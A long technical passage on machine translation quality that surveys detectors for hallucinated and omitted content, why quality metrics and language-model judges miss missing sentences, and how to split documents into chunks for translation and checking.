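In the 3,415 translations that Guerreiro and colleagues annotated, the counter raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. The margin of two is probably one reason. "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" contains "the name of aporia" twice, while no sequence in its source occurs more than once. The difference is only one, so the sentence passes. The water notice with its repeated line about showering passes too. A margin of one would catch both, but it would also flag correct translations from German, where word endings change.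 *Die neue Heizung* and *der neuen Heizung* both become "the new heating system", so correct English may repeat a sequence that the German doesn't. A sensible compromise is a margin of one for sequences of six or more words, which rarely recur by accident.

Compression detects loops without requiring a fixed sequence length. Programs such as gzip replace each repeated stretch of text with a short reference to the earlier copy. The compression ratio, which is the original size divided by the compressed size, is roughly 2 for ordinary prose of a few thousand characters but can exceed 30 for a 40-character sentence repeated 50 times. In the coffee machine example, the three extra warnings lengthen the translation by about half but add only a few bytes to the compressed file, so the ratio rises by nearly half.

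A checker also needs to compress the source, because a form full of identical lines compresses well even before translation. The checker can then divide the translation's compression ratio by the source's and look for passages where the result is far above the document's average. This doesn't work well on one or two sentences, which are too short to compress reliably. Neither method finds a passage that the software has translated twice in different words, which can happen where chunks overlap.

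Another check flags a translation that appears for several different source sentences. It did worse than the counter. Of the 47 translations it flagged, 18 were correct, 19 had other errors and only 10 were hallucinations.

### What each detector measures

Detectors for invented content differ most in what they need. Users of commercial services usually have only the source and the translation, so they can't use the first three detectors in this table.

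| Detector | What it measures | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | How probable the model found its own translation | Token probabilities |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | How much each output token depends on the source | Full access to the model |
| Attention shape | Whether attention to the source looks abnormal | The model's attention weights |
| Similarity or entailment | Whether the two texts have the same meaning | Both texts and a small open model |
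| Error-span model | Which words of the translation are wrong | Both texts and a trained model |
| Prompted language model | Whatever the prompt asks for | Both texts and a language model |

Sequence probability is the average log-probability per token, which beam search commonly uses to rank translations. It needs almost no extra computation, but a rare word can lower it as much as an invented one. In one test, the correct translation of the one-word text "Kemet." averaged −2.76, or a probability of about 6% per token. A Spanish sentence with two words that annotators had marked as hallucinated averaged −0.39, or about 68%. Users without access to the probabilities can have an open model score the finished translation, but the result then depends on how well that model handles the languages. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) used this method for Sinhala-to-English translations.

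ALTI+ estimates how much of each prediction comes from the source and how much from the output so far. It treats the result of each layer as a sum of vectors, one per token, and measures how much each vector contributes. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, add up the source tokens' contributions to each output token, then average these totals over the translation. That average can hide a short stretch of invented content. If five tokens in a passage of 100 had a source contribution of 0.2 and the rest 0.6, the average would fall only from 0.60 to 0.58.

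The experiments with typing errors showed that a low source share is also not a reliable sign by itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues therefore built a detector that tracks which source tokens contribute and whether this changes as the translation progresses. It outperformed detectors based on quality estimation and large pretrained models on English-Chinese and German-English data.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, look for abnormal attention. They average the attention that each source token receives over the whole translation, which gives a distribution that adds up to one. Optimal transport then measures how much of this attention would have to move to turn the distribution into a normal one. In the simplest version, normal means equal attention to all *n* source tokens, and the distance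 is

$$W = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\pi_i - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

where *π*ᵢ is the attention on source token *i*. If four tokens receive 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the distance is 0.60. If they receive 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, it is only 0.10. A second version compares the distribution with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances. The combined detector uses the first version for extreme cases and the second for the rest.

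Similarity detectors turn the source and the translation into vectors, as sentence aligners do, and measure the angle between them. LaBSE, a model trained to pick the true translation of a sentence from several candidates, is a common choice. Entailment models estimate the probability that one text follows from another. Dale and colleagues multiplied the probabilities for the two directions, but the separate probabilities are more informative. "We are handing out free bottled drinking water" follows from the German sentence in the water notice, but the German doesn't follow from the English, because the English omits *Für Säuglinge* ("for infants"). If the translation adds an invented sentence such as "Please bring proof of identity", the German follows from the English, but not vice versa.

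Error-span models mark individual words. xCOMET, for example, labels stretches of the translation as minor, major or critical errors and gives an overall score. It doesn't classify errors by type, so a checker has to work out whether a marked phrase is invented or mistranslated. It also can't mark a missing sentence, because it only marks text in the translation.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a model of this kind to detect only hallucinations. They made its training examples by corrupting English translations, for example by swapping names or changing numbers. A model could learn to recognise such edits from the English alone, so they tested it again with the Sinhala sources shuffled or removed. Its score for separating good sentences from bad ones, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.970 to chance. This is good evidence that the detector had been comparing the two texts. Anyone who trains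 a detector on artificial errors can run the same test.

### Comparisons on older translation systems

Most of the detailed comparisons of detectors use single sentences translated by systems built only for translation. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which detectors suit which errors.

Guerreiro and colleagues used ten methods to pick a sample of suspicious translations from about 1.3 million, and 60% of the sample was correct. Sequence probability detected hallucinations better than any other method that didn't use a human reference translation. Heavy attention to the source's end-of-sequence token, which researchers had often taken as a warning sign, occurred mostly in correct translations.

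Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues later tested newer detectors on the same data. The scores below use the same scale as CTFAlign's, where guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how many translations without hallucinations a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | False alarms at 90% recall |
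|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Optimal transport, combined | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 48% |
| CometKiwi | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 54% |
| Sequence probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 59% |

Most of the detectors easily detected translations that had nothing to do with the source. Sequence probability did worst on repetition, as expected, since each repeat makes the next one more probable. LaBSE also did less well on repetition, perhaps because a sentence can repeat itself and still have roughly the right meaning. CometKiwi, a quality estimation model trained on more than a million human ratings, was best at finding repetition.

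On the same data, Dale and colleagues measured 0.91 for entailment and 0.85 for ALTI+. Both scores rose to 0.99 on fully detached hallucinations. Despite these scores, at the threshold that caught 90% of all hallucinations, only 26% of LaBSE's alarms were correct, and the other methods did worse. The researchers had chosen these translations because they looked suspicious. Ordinary translations would probably have a lower false-alarm rate, but they would also contain far fewer hallucinations.

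### HalOmi and the detection of omissions

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested whether these results hold for other languages and for omissions. They used the small version of NLLB to translate between English and eight other languages, and between Spanish and Yoruba. Professional translators then marked hallucinated words in the translations and omitted words in the sources. *OTTAWA* (2024), which tests a word aligner on this data, reports 2,865 translations in total, about 160 for each of the 18 directions.

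The ranking of the detectors changed. Averaged over all translation directions, sequence probability was the most stable detector of hallucinations, while the optimal-transport method, which had worked well for German, was close to chance with a different model and other languages. The best score for hallucinations was 0.89 for widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but 0.79 for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Entailment worked well in the first group and fell almost to chance in the second, probably because the underlying model had little training in those languages. BLASER 2.0-QE, a quality estimation model built on multilingual sentence embeddings, was among the best in both groups.

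Omissions were generally harder to detect. The best method reversed ALTI+ and measured how much each source token contributed to the translation as a whole. A low average suggests that the model left some of the source unused. For example, a Spanish translation that left out an English sentence about many other tombs being robbed scored 0.29, while a complete translation of another text scored 0.56. But the correct translation of ":::Jeez." scored 0.36, lower than the 0.39 for a translation that was missing several words, so no single threshold would have sorted all four correctly.

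LaBSE and entailment also found omissions well for the widely used languages, which is useful for anyone without access to the model. Entailment can find omissions because it checks whether the source entails the translation and whether the translation entails the source.

HalOmi has other limits as a guide to long documents. The annotators graded severity by the number of affected words, so the missing *nicht* in the water notice would fall into the mildest category. All translations came from one model, which the researchers had prevented from repeating any sequence of four tokens, so the data can't show how well detectors find loops. The sentences may also be too easy for current language models, as Wu and colleagues found with older test sets.

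### Detecting what language models add

Some of the best evidence on text that language models add comes from Vasileva and Sim, who compared two detectors that need only the source and the translation. One was their company's quality estimation model, further trained on artificial additions. The other aligned the words of the two texts and flagged any two or more consecutive words in the translation with no counterpart in the source.

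The word aligner did very well on obvious cases. Among 4,901 translations into Chinese, Japanese and Russian, it found all 54 additions, and 89% of its flags were correct. The two groups were easy to tell apart, because most of the 54 additions were refusals or comments, and human raters had given all the good translations in the test a perfect score.

Subtle additions were harder to detect reliably. Of 197 Italian translations, 22 contained a small invention. The aligner found 17 of these but also flagged 59 translations that had none, so only 22% of its alarms were correct. The quality estimation model raised no false alarms but found only four of the 22. LaBSE was also inadequate in early tests, because an extra word or two that fits the topic barely changes the meaning of the whole sentence.

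The five inventions that the aligner missed were single words, such as the "breathtaking" added to the sea view. Flagging single words would have produced too many false alarms. Many of the 59 false alarms it did produce came from ordinary differences between languages, such as translating "get" as *avranno a disposizione* ("will have at their disposal"). Only three were explanations of the kind a good translator adds. A better aligner could therefore reduce false alarms considerably, even without solving the harder problem of telling explanations from inventions.

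#### Using a language model as the detector

A language model can also check translations. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, gave open models a source sentence with two translations and asked which one was wrong. The wrong translation contained something the source didn't support, such as a different number or name, an added phrase or a reversed negation. Each language direction had 100 pairs. The table shows the models' F1 scores for English prompts, averaged over six wordings, alongside the scores of a much smaller entailment model.

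| Direction | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| German to English | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| French to English | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The language models did not consistently outperform the entailment model, which needs far less computation. A larger version of Mixtral did worse than the smaller one, partly because it often answered that both translations were wrong or that neither was. The wording of the prompt also affected some models' scores. From English to German, Llama 3 8B scored 0.48 when asked to identify the "hallucination" without a definition, and 0.79 when asked which translation supported the source. Describing the error in plain words is safer than relying on the technical term.

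This task is easier than checking a real document. The models had to choose between two translations, exactly one of which was bad, so guessing would have been right half the time. Someone checking a real document has one translation of each passage, and usually nothing is wrong with it. The test also didn't count omissions as errors. For example, "it is cold" was an acceptable translation of "it is cold and wet".

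In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models in tests on HalOmi. According to Vasileva and Sim's summary, the models outperformed BLASER-QE on widely used languages and roughly matched it on the others.

Newer models still have trouble marking the exact hallucinated words. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested how well GPT-5-mini finds hallucinations in several kinds of text, including 479 translations. On the translations, the model's F1 score was 0.76 for identifying the affected sentences but only 0.44 for marking the words. Without reasoning, the score for words fell to 0.33, so letting the model reason before it answers is worthwhile.

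Some of the errors were disagreements over where a hallucination starts and ends. Across all text types, GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 75% of the stretches that human annotators had marked. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the remaining 25%, it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the annotators. No human checked that judgement, so the 64% is only a rough guide. The translations came from systems that predate large language models, so they contain few of the plausible additions that are hardest to find.

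Scores from different studies are hard to compare because test sets define and measure hallucination in substantially different ways (Belikova and Rykov, 2026, *Mycelium*). Larger collections should make it easier to choose a detector for a particular language. For *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked hallucinations in 350,959 samples covering 38 language pairs. Each pair has 8,000 to 10,000 samples, about 50 times as many per pair as in HalOmi.

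### Why most alarms are false

Many test sets contain far more errors than real translations do. In Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's test data, about half of the sentences were hallucinated. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of good sentences, these false alarms matter little in such data, but they can outnumber the correct detections when hallucinations are rare.

Suppose that one passage in 1,000 contains a hallucination, and that a detector catches 90% of hallucinations and flags 2% of good passages by mistake. In 100,000 passages, there are 100 hallucinations, of which it finds 90. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 good passages. The share of alarms that are right is

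$$\frac{90}{90+1{,}998}\approx 4.3\%$$

At the rate of one in 3,000 that Wu and colleagues measured on short texts, only 1.5% of the alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right at a rate of one in 1,000, the detector could flag at most about 0.09% of good passages. Vasileva and Sim's aligner flagged 34% of good passages in the test with subtle additions.

A detector with these odds can still save a lot of work. If it checked a 200-page contract of 2,500 sentences one sentence at a time, it would flag about 52, two of which would be hallucinated. Someone who knows both languages could check those 52 in an hour or two, far less time than comparing the whole contract would take. But a program that automatically retranslated or deleted every flagged sentence would also change about 50 that were correctly translated.

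Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. With the same rates for both, they would together catch 81% of hallucinations and flag 0.04% of good passages, and about two-thirds of the passages flagged by both would contain hallucinations. In practice, the gain will be smaller, because the same unusual sentences tend to mislead several detectors. For example, most of the methods in HalOmi scored the correct translation of ":::Jeez." as suspicious. Vasileva and Sim instead flagged a translation if either of their detectors raised an alarm. This finds more hallucinations but adds the false alarms of both detectors, so it makes sense only if someone has time to read everything they flag.

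## Whether quality scores, model judges and human raters register these errors

An incomplete translation can still get a good quality score. Most scores are averages over many sentences, so one missing sentence hardly changes the result, and some software never scores missing sentences. Language models used as judges mark fewer errors as the text gets longer. Human raters can miss faults too, but the most detailed recent study of human raters tested consistency rather than completeness.

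Most of the research uses four kinds of score. Wang and colleagues, who built the alignment tool SEGALE, give the input limits for COMET and MetricX.

| Score | How it works | Input limit |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Counts words and short word sequences shared with a human reference translation | None |
| COMET | A trained model rates the translation against the source and a reference | 512 tokens for each text |
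| MetricX-24 | A trained model predicts an MQM penalty from 0 (best) to 25 | 1,536 tokens for all texts together |
| GEMBA | A prompt asks a language model to score the translation or list its errors | The language model's context window |

At 1.3 tokens per English word, COMET's input limit is about 390 words, or a page and a half. BLEU always needs a reference translation, which someone translating a new contract won't have. CometKiwi and MetricX-24-QE, which are versions of COMET and MetricX, need only the source and the translation.

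BLEU penalizes missing text through its brevity penalty. If a translation lacks one sentence in 50 and otherwise has the same length as the reference, the penalty lowers a score of 40 to about 39.2. Different wording in a complete translation can easily lower the score by as much.

### Deleting sentences and scoring the rest

Before building SEGALE, Wang and colleagues tested whether MetricX-24 could reliably detect missing sentences in a long text. If it had, they could have used it to score whole documents up to its length limit instead of building SEGALE. They used the same WMT translations as in their later tests of SEGALE, joined the sentences of each document, and excluded documents whose source and translation together exceeded 1,024 tokens.

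As in those tests, they simulated omissions by deleting sentences from the translation, and additions by deleting sentences from the source and reference, but they deleted only one or two sentences per document. They then compared MetricX-24's ranking of the documents with the human ranking. The metric showed "limited sensitivity" to both errors, with or without a reference, although all the texts were within its input limit.

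This experiment tested rankings, so it doesn't show how often deleting a sentence made a document's score worse. The metric's developers at Google measured that more directly in *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). They paired translations with damaged copies and counted how often the undamaged version got the better score, which would happen half the time by chance. For omissions, they deleted a sentence or, if the translation had only one, the last 20% to 80% of its words. For repetition, they repeated the whole translation.

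| Version, with a reference | Omission | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 | 58% | 38% |
| MetricX-24, trained without extra data | 69% | 88% |
| MetricX-24, final version | 96% | 99% |

The older metric scored the doubled translation higher more often than not. Metrics learn from human ratings of real translations, few of which contain omissions or repetitions. Training on artificial examples of missing text corrected most of the problem with omissions, and a wider range of human ratings was enough to correct the problem with repetition.

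These results and those of Wang and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. MetricX-24 may usually give a worse score when a sentence is missing, but by too little to outweigh other differences between documents. The artificial examples were also mostly single sentences, so the missing part was a large share of the text. Google tested a model with 13 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues used a smaller version in their main experiments.

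Even a metric that ranked every such pair correctly would be of limited use to someone with only one translation, because a poor score alone doesn't show that something is missing. A small omission can also lower human ratings more than automatic scores. *Omnilingual MT* describes a translation that left out "man", used as an informal address. Human raters scored it very low, but the automatic scores were much higher than expected.

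The newer version in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) is built on a language model that can take up to 128,000 tokens. It no longer caps scores at 25, because the penalties for a long passage can add up to more than that. It agreed better with human scores for individual segments than MetricX-24 did, but overall agreement with human scores doesn't show whether the metric detects one missing sentence in a long document.

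### What happens when a deletion shifts the sentences

*MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested eight metrics on translations from English into French, Spanish and German by a strong system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a weaker one, Aya 23. The documents averaged 11.3 sentences. In up to 150 documents per language, the study removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences. It also tested a harmless change, splitting sentences in two at a comma.

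Each metric scored the documents in windows of 1, 3, 6 or 9 sentences. A window of three covers sentences 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on. The document's score is the average over all windows. Accuracy was the share of documents for which the original scored better than the altered version, so guessing would again give 50%.

Nearly all metrics were 90% to 100% accurate on the three harmful changes when the window was one sentence, but accuracy generally fell as the windows grew. For removed sentences, the accuracy of GEMBA-MQM, the version of GEMBA that lists errors, rose from about 90% with one sentence to 93% with three, then fell to 75% with nine. The researchers ran it on the small model GPT-4o-mini and note that a larger model or a better prompt might do better.

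The high accuracy with single sentences is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the software pairs sentences after a removal. Suppose a translation of the water notice omits only sentence 2, about 1962. If the software pairs sentences by position, it compares source sentence 2 with "Do not drink the tap water until further notice", source sentence 3 with the line about showering, and so on. One trivial omission spoils seven of the eight comparisons and leaves the last source sentence unpaired.

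Dahan and colleagues acknowledge that removing sentences makes the metrics compare sentences that are no longer translations of each other. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, found that every metric they tested consistently scored a real translation above an unrelated one. So the 90% to 100% probably reflects how well metrics detect mismatched sentences, which is much easier than detecting that a sentence is missing.

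Larger windows reduce the mismatch. With three sentences per window, the software would compare source sentences 3 to 5 of the notice with the translations of sentences 4 to 6, so the window would still contain the translations of two of the three. If a window covered the whole notice, only the sentence about 1962 would have no translation to match. The results for nine-sentence windows, which are worse, are therefore a better guide to whether a metric detects missing text.

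If a checker scores a translation sentence by sentence without first aligning it with the source, and the scores suddenly become very poor and stay that way, a sentence is probably missing or extra where the poor scores begin.

#### Repeated and split sentences

When MetricX-24-QE scored one sentence at a time, it gave the version with repeated sentences the better score in more than half of the documents. The problem disappeared with windows of three sentences. Dahan and colleagues suggest that the metric confuses length with the severity of errors, but that should make a longer text score worse. Their explanation also assumes that the metric scores a sentence and its copy together, which is hard to reconcile with the shifted pairs. Google's 99% for repetition came from a larger model that used a reference translation, so it doesn't rule out this failure.

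The metrics also penalised harmless splits, so a lower score does not prove that content is missing. With single sentences, BLEU and two other measures of similarity to the reference scored the split version lower in 95% to 97% of documents. COMET did so in 76% of documents with single sentences and 89% with longer windows, and CometKiwi in 68% and 85%. If the software treats the two halves as separate sentences, a split also shifts later sentence pairs, which may explain some of the lower scores.

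Dahan and colleagues recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise, since missing sentences are harder to notice in larger windows, and scoring each sentence alone hides inconsistencies between them. They also found that MetricX scores change with window length even when the translation does not, so scores for single sentences cannot be compared with scores for whole paragraphs.

### How an average hides a missing sentence

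Suppose a missing sentence gets a COMET score of 0, as in SEGALE. If a document has 50 sentences and the other 49 score 0.85, the average is

$$\frac{49\times 0.85+0}{50}=0.833$$

The omission has lowered the score by 0.017. In general, if *k* of *n* sentences are missing and the others average *s*, the score falls by *ks*/*n*. The effect of a single omission shrinks as the document grows:

| Sentences in the document | Average with one missing | Loss |
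|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.765 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.833 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.848 | 0.0017 |
| 2,500 | 0.8497 | 0.0003 |

A slightly better translation of the remaining sentences makes up for this. If another system also omits one sentence in 50 but scores 0.87 on the other 49, its average is 0.853, which ranks it above a complete translation with an average of 0.85. If the software doesn't score missing sentences, the omission doesn't lower the average.

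Kocmi and colleagues used an average of this kind to test Cohere's translation model on a long text. They joined two English documents into one of about 9,900 words and had each system translate it into nine languages, with one request per language. They split the translations into 85 segments and averaged the xCOMET scores. Cohere's model came second to DeepL.

The segments average about 116 words. If one were missing and the others scored 0.85, the average score would fall by only 0.01. DeepL's first place is good evidence that it translated a long text well overall, but it could still have left out a paragraph.

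A list of the worst-scoring sentences is more useful for finding omissions than the average score. A missing sentence with a score of 0 goes to the top of the list whether the document has 50 sentences or 2,500. The list still depends on the aligner, and SEGALE failed to report at least four in ten missing sentences in its paper's tests.

### Language models as judges

Language models are attractive judges because they can read a whole document at once and explain what is wrong with it, but they tend to become less thorough as the document gets longer. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models the same translations as short segments, whole documents and groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens for source and translation together. They prompted the models to mark any omissions and specified that the translation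 had to cover the whole source.

The models marked significantly fewer errors when they received the same translations as longer texts. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of error reports when it received a document whole, and about 1,000 when it checked the same document segment by segment. GPT-4o and the smaller Claude model also ranked translation systems less accurately when the texts were longer.

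Domhan and Zhu suggest that models are unused to giving answers as long as a complete list of the errors in a long document. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of replies had fewer than 516 tokens, and such a list is often much longer. A short list may therefore mean only that the model stopped before listing every error.

#### Four remedies

The researchers tried several ways to make the judges more consistent:

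- Adding five example evaluations of about the same length as the test document helped only slightly.
- Asking for an overall score as well as a list of errors didn't solve the problem by itself.
- Giving the model both full texts but asking about one sentence of the translation at a time made the number of errors much steadier. On long texts, the marks also matched those of human annotators better.
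- Training GPT-4o further on 43,307 evaluations of different lengths also made it more consistent. It marked fewer errors in short texts than the other methods but still ranked systems well.

The one-sentence method, called focus sentence prompting, has a serious weakness for this purpose. It goes through the translation sentence by sentence, so it can't penalise sentences that were left out. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge this and recommend the trained judge where possible.

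However, they didn't measure omissions separately, so it is unclear how many the trained judge would find. One of their measures compares the characters marked by the judge with those marked by people, so a judge could do well on it without finding any missing sentences.

A sensible alternative would be to ask where each source sentence appears in the translation. This could be expensive if every request includes both full texts. For the 200-page contract, 2,500 requests of at least 130,000 tokens each would total more than 300 million tokens. Providers often charge less for text repeated across requests, but sending smaller chunks would save far more.

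#### Why gaps are hard to see

Research outside translation supports asking about specific content. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what had been removed from a text when given both versions. The models did poorly, and they did worse when less was missing, which suggests that a single lost clause would be hard for them to find. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each omission. A likely reason is that attention works on the tokens in a text, and there are no tokens where content has been removed.

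Additions were much easier to find than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the models in that test had F1 scores of 86% to 99.5% for inserted text and scored 56.9% lower on average for omissions. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the 2026 study found the same weakness in judges of AI-written medical notes. In one example, researchers removed an important examination finding from a note. A judge that assessed the whole note approved it, while a method that checked each fact separately reported the finding as missing.

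Neither study involved translation, where the judge also has to match content across languages, but both suggest that "Does the translation include the deadline of 15 February?" is a better question than "Is anything missing?" The list of deadlines has to come from the source, because an incomplete translation may not mention them.

### How competitions count omissions

Metrics can do well in competitions without being good at finding omissions. GemSpanEval, the error-marking model that Juraska and colleagues entered in WMT's 2025 evaluation task, can mark omitted words in the source. But the error-marking part of the task counted only errors marked in the translation, so finding omissions did not raise a model's score.

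For 2026, WMT asked entrants to report whether each segment had no omission, a minor one or a major one. This is an improvement, but a segment can have several sentences, and the label doesn't show which or how many are missing. The main measure compares marked stretches of the translation, and the task description doesn't explain how the omission labels affect it.

WMT (2026) also introduced a task in which metrics are used to classify segments as error-free or not. This classification is closer to what a buyer needs to know than a score of 0.85. In the same competition, the reference translations came from people correcting machine translations or from automatic methods. If a reference omits the same sentence as the translation being evaluated, comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

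### What human raters record

Human raters don't always record the errors they can see. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* tested this on English-to-Korean translations by nine systems and a human translator. Ten professional translators marked errors in each segment and scored it from 0 to 100. They saw the segment alone, in a document translated by one system, or in a document that mixed segments from several systems. In the mixed documents, names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one segment to the next.

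The study collected 18,420 of these judgements, and mixing the systems made almost no difference:

| | Segment alone | One system | Several systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Errors marked per judgement | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Judgements with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Seconds per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

The researchers had decided to treat scores up to 3 points apart as equivalent. All 14 automatic metrics also gave equivalent scores to the mixed and the ordinary documents, and ranked the systems in the same order.

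Raters could notice the inconsistencies. In a separate test, three raters compared 102 pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that read like the work of a single translator. They chose the same system's passage 87.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the scoring method gave raters no way to record problems that affect the whole document. A high score from this method is therefore weak evidence that a translation is consistent.

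The experiment doesn't show that raters overlook missing text, because it didn't remove any. The mixed documents kept all the source segments in their original order, each with a translation. Raters can also find a missing sentence by comparing a single segment with its source, whereas a change in terminology is visible only across segments. The scoring method allows raters to mark omissions.

Even when raters notice an omission, averaging can hide it. If one of 50 segments is missing and scores 0 while the others score 86, the document's score falls by 1.7 points, which is within the margin that this study treated as no difference. To measure how many omissions raters find, researchers could delete sentences from some documents and count how many of the gaps the raters mark. Placing gaps near both the beginning and the end would help test whether raters become less careful over a long document.

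### Which score to use for which question

No single number covers completeness, accuracy and consistency, so the right score depends on what the user wants to know.

| Question | What to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence or paragraph missing or extra? | The null-alignment ratio, with a list of the unmatched sentences | Misses some omissions |
| Has a large part disappeared? | Length ratios for each paragraph, or the brevity penalty if there is a reference | Repeated text can hide the loss |
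| Is something missing inside a sentence? | A judge or bilingual reader who checks each source sentence | Slow, and judges make mistakes |
| Which system translates this kind of text better? | Average COMET or MetricX scores for aligned sentences, with the worst score for unmatched ones | Says little about a single omission |
| Which passages should a reviewer read first? | The worst scores from CometKiwi or MetricX-24-QE | Fluent errors may score well |
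| Are terms and style consistent? | A reader who answers exactly that question | Doesn't test completeness |
| Is the translation safe to use? | An MQM review that lists every critical error | Needs someone who knows both languages |

Users can also test whether a tool detects omissions in their own documents. They can score a translation they know to be complete, delete one important sentence and score it again. If the two scores differ no more than the scores of two good translations of the same text, the tool's score can't show whether the next translation is complete.

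## Splitting a document, checking the parts and retrying the ones that fail

No score or judge reliably shows that a long translation is complete, so it is safer to translate in pieces small enough to check one by one. This means cutting the document into chunks, translating them in order with the rest of the document available as context, checking each reply before accepting it, and retranslating the chunks that fail. Good evidence supports splitting, and some supports retrying. Researchers have tested the automatic checks much less, and a final polishing pass improves style more than completeness.

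### How large the pieces should be

Single sentences are the easiest unit to check, but translating them one at a time lowers quality. All nine models that Tan and colleagues tested did better with chunks of about 2,048 words than with segments of 20 to 50 words. The researchers also tried paragraphs of about 200 words. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Segments | Paragraphs | Long chunks |
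|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

For seven of the nine models, most of the improvement came with the step from segments to paragraphs. GPT-5.2 was an exception and gained most from the long chunks.

The language model that gave these scores can overlook missing text, so Tan and colleagues also calculated BLEU as a rough check for lost content. From segments to long chunks, BLEU rose for five models and fell for four, by one point at most, so large losses are unlikely.

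Small gaps are easier to detect in shorter chunks, since a missing 20-word sentence is about 7% of a 300-word chunk but only 1% of a 2,048-word one. For contracts, where a lost sentence matters more than slightly stiff prose, chunks of 200 to 400 words are a sensible compromise.

### Showing the model the full source first

A model that receives only clause 14 of a contract can't use the definitions in clause 1. Hu and colleagues solve this by putting the entire source in the first message of a conversation and then asking for one paragraph per turn. The earlier paragraphs and their translations stay in the conversation, but without the full source at the start, the model would translate the opening paragraphs with almost no context.

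They compared this "source-primed" method with three others on documents from WMT's 2024 competition. The table shows average BLEU over 11 language directions when the prompt included no example translations.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one reply | 32.0 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Each paragraph separately | 31.8 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
| One paragraph per turn | 31.7 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
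| One paragraph per turn, full source first | 32.5 | 23.2 | 21.5 |

The source-primed method scored highest for all three models, but its lead for GPT-4o-mini depends on one direction, English into Hindi, where the plain conversation scored only 19.7, compared with 26.6 for separate paragraphs. Across the other ten directions, showing the source first added just 0.1 points to the plain conversation's score.

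Output length is more relevant to completeness. As described earlier, whole-document translations were too short for the ten longest documents, and translating in parts reduced the shortfall even without a conversation. Splitting therefore seems to be responsible for the improvement in completeness, while the conversation mainly supplies context. Hu and colleagues compared total lengths but did not count missing sentences.

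The method doesn't suit every model. TowerInstruct, a version of Tower trained to follow translation instructions, did worse in most language directions when it translated segments within a conversation than when it translated them separately, perhaps because it was trained mostly on single requests. Sending each chunk separately may work better for dedicated translation models.

In a conversation, the model also processes the same text again with each request. A 30-page contract has about 7,500 words, or roughly 10,000 tokens. If the user sends the full source first and then 25 chunks of 400 tokens, and each translation is about as long as its source, the 25 requests add up to about 500,000 input tokens. Discounts for repeated text can lower the cost, because the earlier turns never change.

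### Avoiding a short last chunk

Software often fills each chunk to a maximum length before starting another. With a limit of 512 tokens, a text of 1,100 tokens gives two full chunks and a remainder of 76 tokens, which has little context. *Doc2FRC*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, sets a minimum as well as a maximum. With a range of 256 to 512 tokens, the same text can become three chunks of about 367 tokens each.

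In practice, cuts have to fall between sentences, so the chunks can't all be equal. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, like the sentence aligners described earlier, to find the best available cuts. Let *ℓ*(*j*, *i*) be the number of tokens in sentences *j* + 1 to *i*, and *C* a cost that depends on the length of a chunk. With *m* as the minimum, *M* as the maximum and *f*(0) = 0, the lowest cost of dividing the first *i* sentences is

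$$f(i)=\min_{\substack{j<i\\ m\le \ell(j,i)\le M}}\big[f(j)+C(\ell(j,i))\big]$$

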